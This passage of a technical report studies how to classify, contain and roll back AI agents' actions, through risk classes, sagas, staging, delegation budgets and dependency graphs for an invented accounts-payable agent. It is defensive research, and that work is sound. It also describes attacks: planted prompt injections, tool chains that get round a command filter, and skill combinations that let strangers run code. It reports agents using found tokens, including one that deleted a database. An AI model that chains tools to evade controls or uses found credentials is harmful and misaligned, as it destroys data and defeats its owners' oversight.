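Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4. They applied these classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. In the table, the "principal" is the actor whose authority and means of recovery are being assessed.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
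| R0, no effect | No external state change within the declared boundary | Act autonomously | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and nobody beyond its control has observed the change | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent state, at a cost that is bounded and knowable | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
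| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask for each action | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never autonomous | 115 (21.5%) |

An action with several effects gets the highest class that applies to any of them, and an unrecognised action gets R4. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can later delete the message. A company can lower some actions to R1 by saving a copy first, but the software must confirm the copy before the action runs. If the copy fails, the original class applies.

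The classes don't measure severity. A payment that a company can compensate for may still leave it short of cash for a week, so the company also needs limits on payment amounts.

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are labeled R4 and only 31 are labeled R1. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and the counts don't measure how often agents use each tool.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings proposed by an AI system. Of those ratings, 75 (50.7%) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The 50.7% measures agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody has established the right answers, the reviewer wasn't independent, and heAI's suggestions were visible during the review. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, the classes with the least agreement. Weighting each class by its share of the registry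 raises the match to about 74%, but that figure has the same weaknesses.

The reviewer disagreed most often with the labels in the restorable class, R1, and moved 30 of its 31 tools to higher classes. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who would have to repair it, and both vary between companies. A company therefore shouldn't rely on a published R1 label until it has tested the restoration in its own systems.

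The protocol's built-in hints are no substitute, because they can mark a tool as read-only or destructive but can't express that a compensating action exists. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes, 118 of 481 comparable tools got a different label from the one in the registry. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) finds that the hints don't fully express any of the capabilities that reliable multi-step work needs.

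### Would the classes have stopped attacks?

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where different policies would have paused the agent for approval. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark had planted malicious instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could link 29 of the successful attacks to a particular action.

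Once the agent has read data, the policy raises to R4 any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. This policy would have paused all 29 attack actions, while the simpler rule of asking before every write would have paused 18.

All 11 extra catches depend on the policy treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out. That is a reasonable precaution, because a web address can carry information to whoever runs the site. But if the policy treats web visits as ordinary reading, it also catches only 18.

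The classes didn't reduce the number of interruptions. On 1,209 harmless runs, the policy would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule, or about 1.6 per run in both cases. All the runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, and a replay can't show what would have happened after a pause.

### When restoring the old state erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi's small recovery tests are more useful to a company planning a rollback. In the file tests, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed it. Restoring the saved copy erased the other writer's work in all eight cases. Another program restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. It made no restoration in any of the eight cases, so the agent's edit stayed in place.

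A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, gave the best results. When the agent and another writer had edited different paragraphs, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's in all four cases. When they had edited the same line, the merge did not go through in any of the four cases.

The researchers found the same problem in a SQLite database. The agent created a table, someone added a row, and the undo deleted the table with the row in it. The database then matched its starting state, so a test that compared only those two states would have counted the undo as a complete recovery. In Git, which tracks versions of code, the undo was set to remove "the latest commit". A colleague had committed after the agent, so the undo took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's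 file survived on disk.

A conditional update avoided this by restoring the old value only if the record still held the value the agent had written. If someone had since changed that value, the update did nothing.

The invented company could restore supplier records this way. If the purchasing department corrects the supplier's delivery address at 13:00, restoring the whole earlier version would erase the correction. The company should therefore put back only the account number, and only if it still ends in 7702. This may still fail if two people write at the same moment, which the researchers didn't test because they had the writers take turns.

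### Sagas: compensating step by step

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a version of this problem for database transactions that run for hours or days. A database usually locks the records a transaction uses until the transaction finishes, so everyone else who needs them has to wait.

They proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction, T₁ to Tₙ, takes effect at once and releases its records. The programmer also supplies compensating transactions, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

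T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Either every step succeeds, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

Garcia-Molina and Salem use the example of a customer reserving seats on several flights. To cancel a seat, the compensating transaction subtracts one from the number of reservations. It can't write back the number from before the booking, because other customers may have reserved seats since then. Compensation can therefore preserve later work that a full restore would erase.

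In the accounts-payable scenario, the agent might enter an invoice, reserve money in the budget and schedule the payment. If scheduling fails, the software releases the money and then voids the invoice. In the meantime, anyone who reads the budget sees the money as reserved, because a saga doesn't hide its partial results.

Compensation can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes it as a separate operation that has its own permissions and dependencies and may not reverse every consequence. For example, a supplier can refund a payment but may already have reported the company to a credit agency. The compensation code also has to survive a crash, as Garcia-Molina and Salem note, so a company should write and test it in advance instead of asking the agent to improvise.

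The last step of a saga needs no compensation if completing it ends the saga, because no later step can fail. So it makes sense to put the step that is hardest to undo last.

Agents make sagas harder because one task may touch several systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains that undoing the task means returning all of them to the same logical point, using snapshots for systems that keep versions and compensating actions for the rest. If several agents work at once, cancelling one agent's task must not undo another's work.

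### When nobody knows whether the action happened

Before compensating for an action, the software has to determine whether it took effect. If the connection drops after a payment request, the payment may or may not have gone through. Repeating the request could charge the customer twice, and issuing a refund could return money that was never taken.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 simulated business workflows, running each one normally and then with a fault in which the change succeeded but the confirmation never arrived. Two small open models completed 84% of the normal runs but recovered from the fault in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

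Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. They completed 79% of normal runs, but when the software retried after an error, they recovered in 21% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Retrying duplicated effects in 58% of trials. The recovery rate rose to 97% when the receiving systems detected and ignored repeated requests.

Retrying worked in 78% of cases when the fault came before any change. On four workflows where the fault interrupted a change partway through, retrying never worked, and checking the current state first worked only 26% of the time. Duplicate detection in the payment system would therefore solve only part of the problem, and the company also needs a way to repair a half-finished change.

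### Holding effects in an outbox

A company can often avoid the need for compensating actions by staging the agent's work, which means holding back its effects until the task is complete. The agent works on a private copy of the records, and its outgoing messages and payments wait in an outbox. If the whole task passes its checks, the software commits it by applying the changes to the live records and releasing the contents of the outbox. Otherwise, it discards both.

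Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built Cordon, a system that works this way. It also records which results the agent used to produce each later result, so it can check combinations of steps. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is allowed on its own, but the message may contain the key. Cordon can trace the message back to the log before releasing it.

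Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An agent without protection caused the harm in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed both the workflows and the stand-ins, so the comparison probably favours their system, but it shows that staging can catch harm that is invisible in a single step.

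Staging increased the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every request. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it.

Cordon can't undo an effect after releasing it, and it can't roll back changes made through tools it doesn't monitor. After a crash, it doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Staging doesn't suit an action whose result the agent needs before it can continue, such as asking a supplier a question.

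The invented company's daily payment run holds payments until 16:00, somewhat like an outbox, but the delay helps only if a person or a program checks them before then.

### Looking for an undo first, or rewinding the agent

Before an agent acts, the software in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches a hand-written map of the available tools for a sequence of steps that would reverse the action. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or no such sequence exists.

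The tests covered six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but most did worse on retail tasks, where the software often blocked returns and exchanges that are hard to reverse but that customers may legitimately want.

The search may not explain the airline gains, because with one model, a version that blocked almost every change did about as well as the full system. POLAR also never carried out the undo sequences it found, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would work.

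*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, lets an agent go back after a mistake. It saves the agent's context and working files together at each step, so an agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%.

When the researchers rewound the agent's context but not the files it was working on, the two no longer matched, and the success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. Rewinding the files but not the context gave 65.9%.

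AgentRewind restores only the agent's working folder. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so an agent that returns to any checkpoint may repeat them. If the agent pays a supplier and then returns to a point before the payment, its context no longer contains the payment, so it may pay again.

Banks and payment systems often catch repeated payments by their reference numbers. But Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that a restored agent may write a slightly different request with a new reference, which the bank treats as a new payment. In their tests with a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, compared with none in ten runs without a restore.

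The company can prevent this by storing the list of released payments where restoring a checkpoint won't change it. A rule that accepts only one payment per invoice, which stopped the split transfers in Forrester's example, would also block the duplicate, whatever reference the agent wrote.

### Classifying the accounts-payable agent's three tools

The classes below assume that the agent's account can cancel payments it has scheduled and that the supplier system keeps old versions.

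| Tool | Before the 16:00 run | After the 16:00 run |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | R0 | R0 |
| Edit a supplier's bank details | R1 if the company allows an immediate restore of the previous version; otherwise R3, because people must confirm the change | Same as before if no payment used the new number; R3 or R4 if one did |
| Schedule a payment | R2: the agent can cancel it, but a cancelled entry stays in the books | R2 if a regular supplier has agreed to deduct overpayments from the next invoice; R3 if the bank or recipient must return the money; R4 if nobody can recover it |

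Someone can still correct the supplier record after the run, but that won't recover the money. Waghmare and Sufi raise the action's class because they count its consequences as well as the record it changed.

Zhai and colleagues are stricter and class any settled financial transaction as irreversible. That is sensible when the recipient is unknown, but it seems too strict for a €200 overpayment to a supplier who invoices every week.

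The control has to assign a class when the agent schedules the payment, before anyone knows whether the payment is wrong. R2 is reasonable only if there is enough time to notice a mistake and cancel, which there is if payments scheduled after 15:00 wait for the next day's run. Without that cut-off, a payment scheduled at 15:59 should count as R3 at best.

If scheduling payments is R3, the suggested policy would require someone to approve all 400 payments a day, which would take more than 13 hours at two minutes each. If it is R2, the agent can work within a pre-approved budget, and staff can concentrate on unusual payments before the run.

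### What a rollback drill measures

A rollback drill is a rehearsal in which staff undo a deliberate mistake. PocketOS had backups but took about two days to find out that it could recover its data. A drill might have revealed that earlier.

The drill should measure the time to restore, from the first wrong change until people can work normally again. The company should record the time taken by detection, decision and repair separately, because repair may be the shortest part. For the accounts-payable agent, restoration has to finish before the payment deadline. If staff discover a wrong account number at 15:20 and need 50 minutes to correct it and cancel the affected payments, they will finish at 16:10, ten minutes after the 16:00 payment run.

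It should also measure how much data the company loses. Suppose the company backs up its database every midnight and restores the whole database at 15:00. The database returns to its state at midnight, which engineers call the recovery point. By 15:00 the agent has been working for seven hours, so the company loses about 357 of the agent's writes, along with everything employees entered that day. Restoring a single field from its version history would lose none of that data.

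Finally, the drill should check whether later legitimate work survives the rollback. Otherwise, a method that erases a day's work could get full marks. After the agent makes the deliberate mistake, a colleague should change another field in the same record and schedule an unrelated payment. Both changes should still be there after the rollback.

Chen and colleagues' test shows why rollback shouldn't be judged by speed alone. They compared Cordon with ordinary Git commands on tasks that an agent had damaged, then checked whether work could continue.

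| Method | Median time for the rollback | Median time for the whole test | Differences left behind (median) | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 milliseconds | 179 milliseconds | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 milliseconds | 111 milliseconds | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore finished the whole test faster than Cordon, but work couldn't continue afterward in any of the 15 trials. Git reset and clean left no differences in the median trial but failed in three trials because they didn't restore file permissions. These were small tests on local files, so a rollback across several company systems will take far longer.

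Drills should interrupt the agent before a change, partway through it, and after it succeeds but before the confirmation arrives, as Sah and colleagues did. They should also interrupt the compensating action, a case that *UndoBench* defines but hasn't tested. The people who would handle a real incident should run the drill with their normal permissions, because a rollback won't help if only an absent administrator can perform it.

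A compensating action that depends on an outsider is harder to rehearse, but the company could send €1 to a cooperative supplier and ask for it back through the normal process. That would show how long repayment takes in the best case, when the recipient is willing. An unwilling recipient may never return the money.

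## What can the agent reach, and what can it complete before anyone decides again?

If the recipient of a wrong payment refuses to return it, rollback can't limit the loss. The possible loss then depends on how much money the agent could send before something stopped it. To find out, examiners list what the agent can use, work out what actions that makes possible, and exclude any actions the controls block.

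### From server failures to agents

The term "blast radius" comes from cloud operations. In a presentation for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Kang (2025) defines it as the maximum impact a system failure might have. Engineers reduce it by dividing a service into separate cells. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares the cells to a ship's watertight compartments, which stop a hole in the hull from flooding the whole ship.

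Cells limit damage less when an agent has credentials for several of them, because it can make the same mistake in each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore defines an agent's blast radius as everything one mistake or compromise can affect before the agent needs a new authorisation. The blast radius depends on the agent's credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools, and on any services that will act on its behalf.

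### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI distinguishes between an agent's reachable surface (what it can access), its effective blast radius (the harm its controls would still allow), and its maximum completed effect (the worst it can complete without another independent decision).

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* uses "blast radius" for something close to OpenAI's maximum completed effect, so a company comparing two assessments should check which definition each one uses.

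An approval step limits the maximum completed effect because the agent can't go past it on its own. It limits the effective blast radius less, because people often approve harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did. Examiners therefore shouldn't treat an action as safe just because it requires approval.

OpenAI's example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies shows another limit of approvals. Suppose the agent handles 40 cases a day but can open 50,000 case files, and a person approves every outgoing message. The agent has already read the file by the time that person sees a draft, so rejecting the draft doesn't remove the customer's details from the model's context or from any logs that contain them. If the agent can also search the web, it might put those details in a query that the approver never sees.

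OpenAI advises limiting both the data an agent can read and what it can send. If this agent could open only the files for that day's cases, the number of exposed files would fall from 50,000 to 40. But access can also be too narrow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes internal deployments in which agents made decisions based on incomplete information because they could see too little.

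### Listing credentials, tools and effects

Examiners can assess one agent in five steps:

1. List its credentials and tools, including credentials it could find.
2. List every effect each tool can have.
3. Combine the tools in pairs and longer chains, and add the effects of each combination.
4. Strike out the effects that an enforced control blocks on every route.
5. Record the worst effect left.

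An agent can use credentials it finds as well as those the company deliberately gave it. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with a token it found in an unrelated file. CX Today's *The AI Agent Security Risks CX Leaders Need to Address* reports that OpenAI models found and used publicly exposed credentials for accounts on other services. Examiners should therefore look for passwords and tokens in the files, messages and code the agent can read.

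According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), agents in enterprises usually run with the access of the person who created them. If a finance director builds an agent to sort invoices, it may also be able to approve payments because the director can.

A tool's name is a poor guide to its effects. One command-line program may both read and delete data, and "edit supplier record" can mean changing a phone number or a bank account. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes an inventory that records each tool's side effects, the scope of the credentials, whether the agent's memory persists and what the agent may do without approval. Comparing the inventories for two releases can reveal a new tool or a missing approval before the new release goes live. The company should repeat the comparison when a supplier updates a tool, because OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may later gain the ability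 to change data.

### Combining the tools

Some effects are possible only when an agent uses several tools together. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The first tool rejects any command that contains a forbidden operation, such as deleting a file. But an agent can write the forbidden operation into a file with the second tool and then run that file with the first.

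Zha and colleagues' software searched 10,121 public tool servers and reported 27,123 possible flaws, 31% of which involved chains of tools. Of those chains, 40.5% had two tools and the rest had three or four, the maximum the search allowed, so checking only pairs of tools could miss most of the chains. Most of the reports were unconfirmed, but 19 of the 20 chains the researchers tested in a sandbox worked. The last tool alone did not produce the same effect in any of those 19 cases.

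The number of possible tool chains grows quickly with their length. An agent with ten tools has 90 ordered pairs, 720 chains of three different tools and 5,040 chains of four. Examiners can keep the review manageable by looking only at chains that start with sensitive or untrusted data and end in a consequential effect.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, did something similar for skills, packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. Their software connected two skills only if the agent could see the first skill's output and supply the second's input, and the data types were compatible. Among 13,598 skills that had passed a marketplace's security review, it found 612 dangerous combinations. Attacks using these combinations succeeded 79.2% of the time on average across three models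 and three agent frameworks. In one combination, one skill reads issues posted on the code-hosting site GitLab and the other installs and runs software projects. A stranger can post an issue with instructions that lead the agent to run the stranger's code.

This kind of analysis is only as good as its list of effects. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels each piece of data with the destinations it may reach. When an agent combines salaries with public news, the resulting summary may go only to destinations allowed for both. The system blocked every attack in one test when experts wrote the tool descriptions, but only 27.3% with naive descriptions.

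Software can also forbid combinations of actions directly. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that keeps a history of the agent's actions during a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. With a complete list of combinations, the system stopped all 544 simulated data thefts in one benchmark. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded.

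### Striking out blocked effects

Examiners should rule out an effect only if the control covers every route to it. The business software company SAP offers a control that seems well suited to supplier records. When someone changes a sensitive field, the software blocks that supplier's account from the payment run until another authorised person confirms the change.

SAP's support article *Dual Control Sensitive Fields for Supplier/Customer Master* explains that this control's block applies to the automatic payment run and not to manual payments in general. If the agent can also make manual payments, it may still be able to pay the new account, so payment redirection has to stay on the list.

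### How much the accounts-payable agent could redirect

The invented company's agent can reach payments worth €1 million on an average day. Its ordinary work includes editing suppliers' bank details and scheduling payments, but together these two actions can send a supplier's money to someone else.

Criminals already trick people into sending them payments, often by posing as a supplier or manager. The FBI's internet crime centre, IC3, lists $3 billion in losses from this type of fraud, called business email compromise, in 2025. Investigators found that Baltimore's accounts-payable department lacked procedures for verifying suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Baltimore Loses Over $803,000 to Fraud Involving Vendor Payments*. An agent can make such fraud easier if it replaces several employees who used to check each other's work. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents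 Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one agent access to email, procurement, accounting and payments can put previously separate financial controls under a single identity.

The company can't forbid the combination, because the agent's job requires both actions. Muruaga's system allows exceptions for pairs of actions that the declared task needs, which leaves those pairs unblocked. It also tracks combinations only within a session, so it wouldn't connect a bank-account change on Monday with a payment in a new session on Thursday.

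The company already requires the supplier and someone in finance to confirm each change of bank details. Suppose that check fails, perhaps because a fraudster has taken over suppliers' mailboxes and the finance team believes the emails. A person must still approve the 20 payments a day above €5,000, which total at least €100,000. The remaining payments, worth up to €900,000 on an average day, could all go to the wrong accounts without anyone approving them.

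So the company adds a rule to the payment system requiring a person to approve any payment that would take the day's total to recently changed accounts above €20,000. If the system enforces this, the agent can redirect at most €20,000 a day, or 2% of an average payment run, without another decision.

The details of this rule matter:

- The limit has to cover all suppliers together. A separate €20,000 limit for each of eight changed accounts would allow €160,000.
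- New suppliers must count as recently changed accounts, and so must any alternative payee. Otherwise the agent could redirect money without editing an existing bank account.
- The limit has to include manual payments.
- An account should stop counting as recently changed only when the supplier confirms, through a contact the company already trusted, that a payment has arrived. If it stopped counting after 30 days, someone could change the account and wait.

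The rule shouldn't create much work. If two of the eight daily edits change a bank account, and each of those suppliers receives one average payment before confirming, the legitimate payments come to about €5,000 a day. But because the limit is daily, a fraud that nobody notices for ten working days could still cost €200,000. The company could prevent this by also limiting the total paid to an account before the supplier confirms it.

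The agent could also overpay genuine suppliers, and the company should limit that too, but it can usually deduct the excess from a later invoice. Redirected payments are harder to recover, so the examiners use them to record the three measures:

| Measure | Accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The invoices and supplier records it can open, and payments worth €1 million on an average day |
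| Maximum completed effect | €20,000 a day redirected to the wrong accounts |
| Effective blast radius | That loss, any further redirected payments that a person wrongly approves, and the effects on systems and teams that rely on the payment data |

### Passing work to other agents

If the agent can delegate work, examiners also have to assess the agents that receive it. Muruaga proposes giving every agent a scope and a budget that software outside the model controls.

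The scope lists the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, as well as forbidden combinations of actions. When an agent delegates a task, the helper gets only the permissions that appear in both the delegating agent's scope and the helper's own role, so delegation can never give the helper extra permissions. The helper also inherits all the forbidden combinations from both.

The budget limits how many times agents can pass work on, the cumulative blast radius, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations that cross domains, and computing cost. When an agent delegates to a helper, the helper inherits the amount already used, so delegating doesn't reset the budget.

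To measure blast radius, the company gives each resource a rating from 0 to 1. For agent i in a chain of delegation, Muruaga defines its reach as:

reach(i) = permitted resources with a rating of at most limit(i) − spent(i)

The theorem is that reach never grows when one agent delegates to the next:

reach(i) ⊆ reach(i − 1)

Every resource the helper may use is also on the delegating agent's list. The helper's limit is no higher than that agent's and its recorded spending is no lower, so its remaining budget is no larger. The helper can therefore reach only what the delegating agent could already reach.

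Suppose the main agent has a limit of 1.0 and has spent 0.2. With 0.8 left, it can reach a customer record rated 0.72 but not a production database rated 0.88. Muruaga suggests cutting the limit by 30% at each handoff, which gives the helper a limit of 0.7 and leaves it 0.5 to spend. The helper can still reach a shared team document rated 0.40, but not the customer record. The cut is optional, and the theorem would still hold if every helper had the same reach as the main agent.

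The theorem assumes that the software narrows the scope at each handoff, that helpers inherit past spending, and that every agent in the chain uses the same ratings. Muruaga tested the system on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handoffs, and it correctly allowed 23 and refused the other 76. This is good evidence that the code follows the design, but weaker evidence of how the system would perform in a real company, because Muruaga wrote both the code and the scenarios.

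The theorem also compares each helper only with the agent above it. If the main agent in the example started three helpers in parallel, each with 0.5 left, they could together spend 1.5, although the main agent had only 0.8. To prevent this, the software has to count all the helpers' spending against one shared budget.

### Shared memory and wrong ratings

Agents can also influence each other without delegating. Suppose a helper agent reads supplier emails and writes summaries in a shared notes file, but can't edit supplier records. A fraudster emails a new account number, the helper copies it into the notes, and the next morning the accounts-payable agent reads it and requests the change. The theorem still holds and the helper has stayed within its scope and budget, but it has influenced a change it had no permission to make.

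*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) finds such routes by linking one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's reach then includes everything that the agents along these links can do. The method is deliberately cautious, because a link shows only that influence is possible.

Parisel scores links between systems partly by how far apart the systems are in the company's structure, and keeps only the links that score above a threshold the company chooses. In a worked example, the threshold is high enough to pick out links between finance and engineering. That threshold would exclude a link between two agents that work only within finance, even if one handles supplier emails and the other pays the suppliers. A company using this method should therefore also keep any link that can lead to a payment, however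 close the systems are.

Wrong ratings cause a different problem. The theorem requires ratings to be consistent, but they don't have to be correct. Muruaga's default formula is:

rating = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Someone who sees a supplier's bank details as one easily corrected field might choose 0.2 for scope, 0.2 for irreversibility and 0.5 for sensitivity, which gives a rating of 0.26. A helper with 0.5 left could then reach the bank details, if its scope permits. Someone who considers the payments that follow might choose 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, which gives a rating of 0.70 and would put the bank details out of the helper's reach. The theorem holds under both ratings.

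The €20,000 rule is safer in this respect because it doesn't depend on a rating. For resources without such a limit, the company has to get the ratings right. It can't choose a sensible value for scope until it knows which systems and people rely on each record.

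## How does one wrong change spread through processes, data, applications and the organisation?

Examiners can use change-impact analysis to find out which systems and people rely on a record. Software engineers developed this method to predict what else a change will affect. *Towards rational and minimal change propagation in model evolution* (2014) describes the usual procedure. The engineer starts from the changed item, finds everything that depends on it, then everything that depends on those items, and continues until there are no more dependent items to find. For an agent, the starting point is the record it changed. The search also has to go beyond software, because a wrong bank account number may eventually stop a delivery.

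### Building the dependency graph

The graph needs four kinds of node:

- processes, such as the daily payment run
- data, such as the supplier record and the ledger
- applications, such as the treasury system
- organisational units, such as the purchasing department

A link runs from one node to another if an error in the first can cause an error in the second. Each link has a trigger, a delay and sometimes a checkpoint that could stop the error. For example, an error in the supplier record reaches the payment run when the run starts at 16:00, up to 24 hours later. The checkpoint on this link is a person's approval, which is required only for payments above €5,000.

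Examiners can then work out how far an error has spread at any moment:

arrival time of a node = shortest total delay along any route that no checkpoint blocks

reached by time t = every node with an arrival time of t or earlier

loss = the sum of the losses at those nodes, from arrival until someone detects the error and stops it

Finding everything connected to one object in a map of an organisation's processes and systems takes very little computing. *EA-Ops* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tested a program that stores such a map. On an artificial map with 50,000 objects and 100,000 links, the search took a median of about 0.6 seconds.

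However, that program follows links in both directions and ignores their type. In a random network with that many links, such a search would typically reach about 98% of the objects, so an examiner would learn almost nothing from it. The graph needs directed links because a wrong supplier record can corrupt a payment report, but the reverse doesn't normally happen.

An item's position in the dependency graph can matter more than the size of the change. *BTAE* (2026) traced dependencies in one code base and found that changes to two foundation files could affect 268 and 238 other items, while a change to a file at the edge could affect only 14. The system therefore focuses mandatory human review on the files that can affect the most items. In accounts payable, a supplier record is like a foundation file, and an invoice is closer to the edge.

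Some nodes matter much more than others, so counting them isn't enough. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system for agents that repair failing online services. The system checks the services within a set number of links of the repair, taking account of each service's traffic and the probability that the repair will degrade it. Using traffic makes sense for a website, where trouble in a busy service affects more users. It would work badly for payments, because the payment run happens once a day and would get a tiny weight. The invented company should instead weight its nodes by money lost and hours of work interrupted.

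### Where the links come from

*A Rule-Based Change Impact Analysis Approach in Software Architecture for Requirements Changes* (2016) divides methods for finding a change's impacts into automated tracing and manual work, such as reading design documents and interviewing people. A company needs both, because software can trace a field from one database to another but may miss the employee who copies the supplier list into a spreadsheet every Monday.

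| Source | Links it can show | Links it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage (records of where data come from and go) | Tables and reports that copy a field | Spreadsheets and emailed files |
| Service traces | Applications that call each other | Jobs that didn't run while someone was tracing, such as month-end closing |
| Configuration database | Applications, the servers they run on and the teams responsible | Recent changes that nobody entered |
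| Process logs | The order of steps and the usual delays | Steps that people complete by phone |
| Enterprise-architecture models | Planned connections between departments and systems | Differences between the plan and current practice |
| Interviews | Workarounds and informal checks | Anything people forget or don't know |

The available evidence suggests that these sources are often incomplete. Banks have had strong reasons to improve their data lineage since 2013, when the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published its principles on risk data. Yet the Committee's newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) reports that tracing data from origin to final use remains a challenge because systems are old, data is scattered and the flows keep changing. It gives no figures.

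Figures exist for a related kind of record, the registers of IT supplier contracts that almost 1,000 EU financial firms submitted in a 2024 trial. ESMA's *The ESAs’ Dry Run exercise* (2024) reports that 6.5% of the registers passed every quality check, and half of the rest failed fewer than five of 116 checks. Many registers were nearly right, and firms have had two years to correct them, but one missing entry can still matter a great deal if it concerns the firm's payment provider.

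Public audits have found gaps even in lists of systems and equipment, which should be easier to keep than lists of the links between them. The US National Archives inspector general's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) found incomplete and inaccurate data in the agency's tracking system. The US Justice Department's inspector general found incomplete and outdated records of information systems, though most of the deficiencies were minor. According to MeriTalk, an audit of Advana, a US defence data platform, found that the office in charge had connected 78 of 387 source systems (20%) without first setting up data-sharing agreements. The auditors concluded that the office had only limited assurance that the transferred data were accurate and complete.

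Companies may not do much better. In a survey by Flexera (2025), 43% of respondents fully understood their IT assets and how those assets affect the business, down from 47% a year earlier. Flexera sells software for tracking such assets, so it benefits from a low number. Comparable figures for service traces and process logs are hard to find.

Even an outdated configuration database can be useful. Forrester's *“CMDB” Is Dead* observes that administrators who need a device's current settings check the device itself. The database is more valuable for tracing which business activity and support staff depend on the device, because the device's settings don't contain that information.

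### Rules hidden inside applications

A map may correctly show that the agent writes to an application, but not what happens inside it. In one *World of Workflows* example, a single tool call led to 88 logged database changes across four tables. In another, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. One rule lowers the employee's clearance because they now have more than three items, and another then removes any equipment that requires the higher clearance. The agent sees only that its assignments succeeded.

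When models could see only the tools' replies, they completed 2% to 8% of the benchmark's longer tasks without breaking a constraint. That share rose to between 14% and 30% when they could also see a log of the database changes. Those were late-2025 models, but a newer model would also need some way to learn about the hidden rules.

*Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) tested how much business rules help models predict the effects of an action. The researchers, most of whom work at ServiceNow, asked models to predict which fields an action would change and what the new values would be, then scored the overlap between predicted and actual changes from 0 to 100. Four leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 scored about 10 without the rules, about 40 with the relevant rules in the prompt, and about 30 when they had to find the rules in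 the system themselves.

Training on past changes helped much less on systems the model had not seen. One model scored 91.6 on systems like those in its training data but about 41 on unfamiliar ones, even when given the rules. Administrators also keep changing the rules, so a dependency graph based on last year's logs may now be wrong.

Making a test change and seeing what happens is safer than asking a model to predict the effects. Nair and colleagues obtained their correct answers by running actions in isolated copies of the systems and reading the audit logs. The invented company could enter a made-up account number in a test copy, run a full day's jobs and search every connected system for that number. This test won't reveal links that the copy lacks, such as those to the bank.

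### One wrong account number over three days

At 10:00 on day one, the accounts-payable agent replaces a supplier's account number ending 3391 with one ending 7702. The required confirmations don't catch the mistake, perhaps because a fraudster controls the supplier's mailbox. The supplier has 12 open invoices due that day, averaging €2,500 and all below the €5,000 approval threshold. The example leaves out the €20,000 daily limit on payments to recently changed accounts to show the full spread.

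| Time | Node | Kind | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 10:00 | Supplier record | Data | The wrong number replaces the right one |
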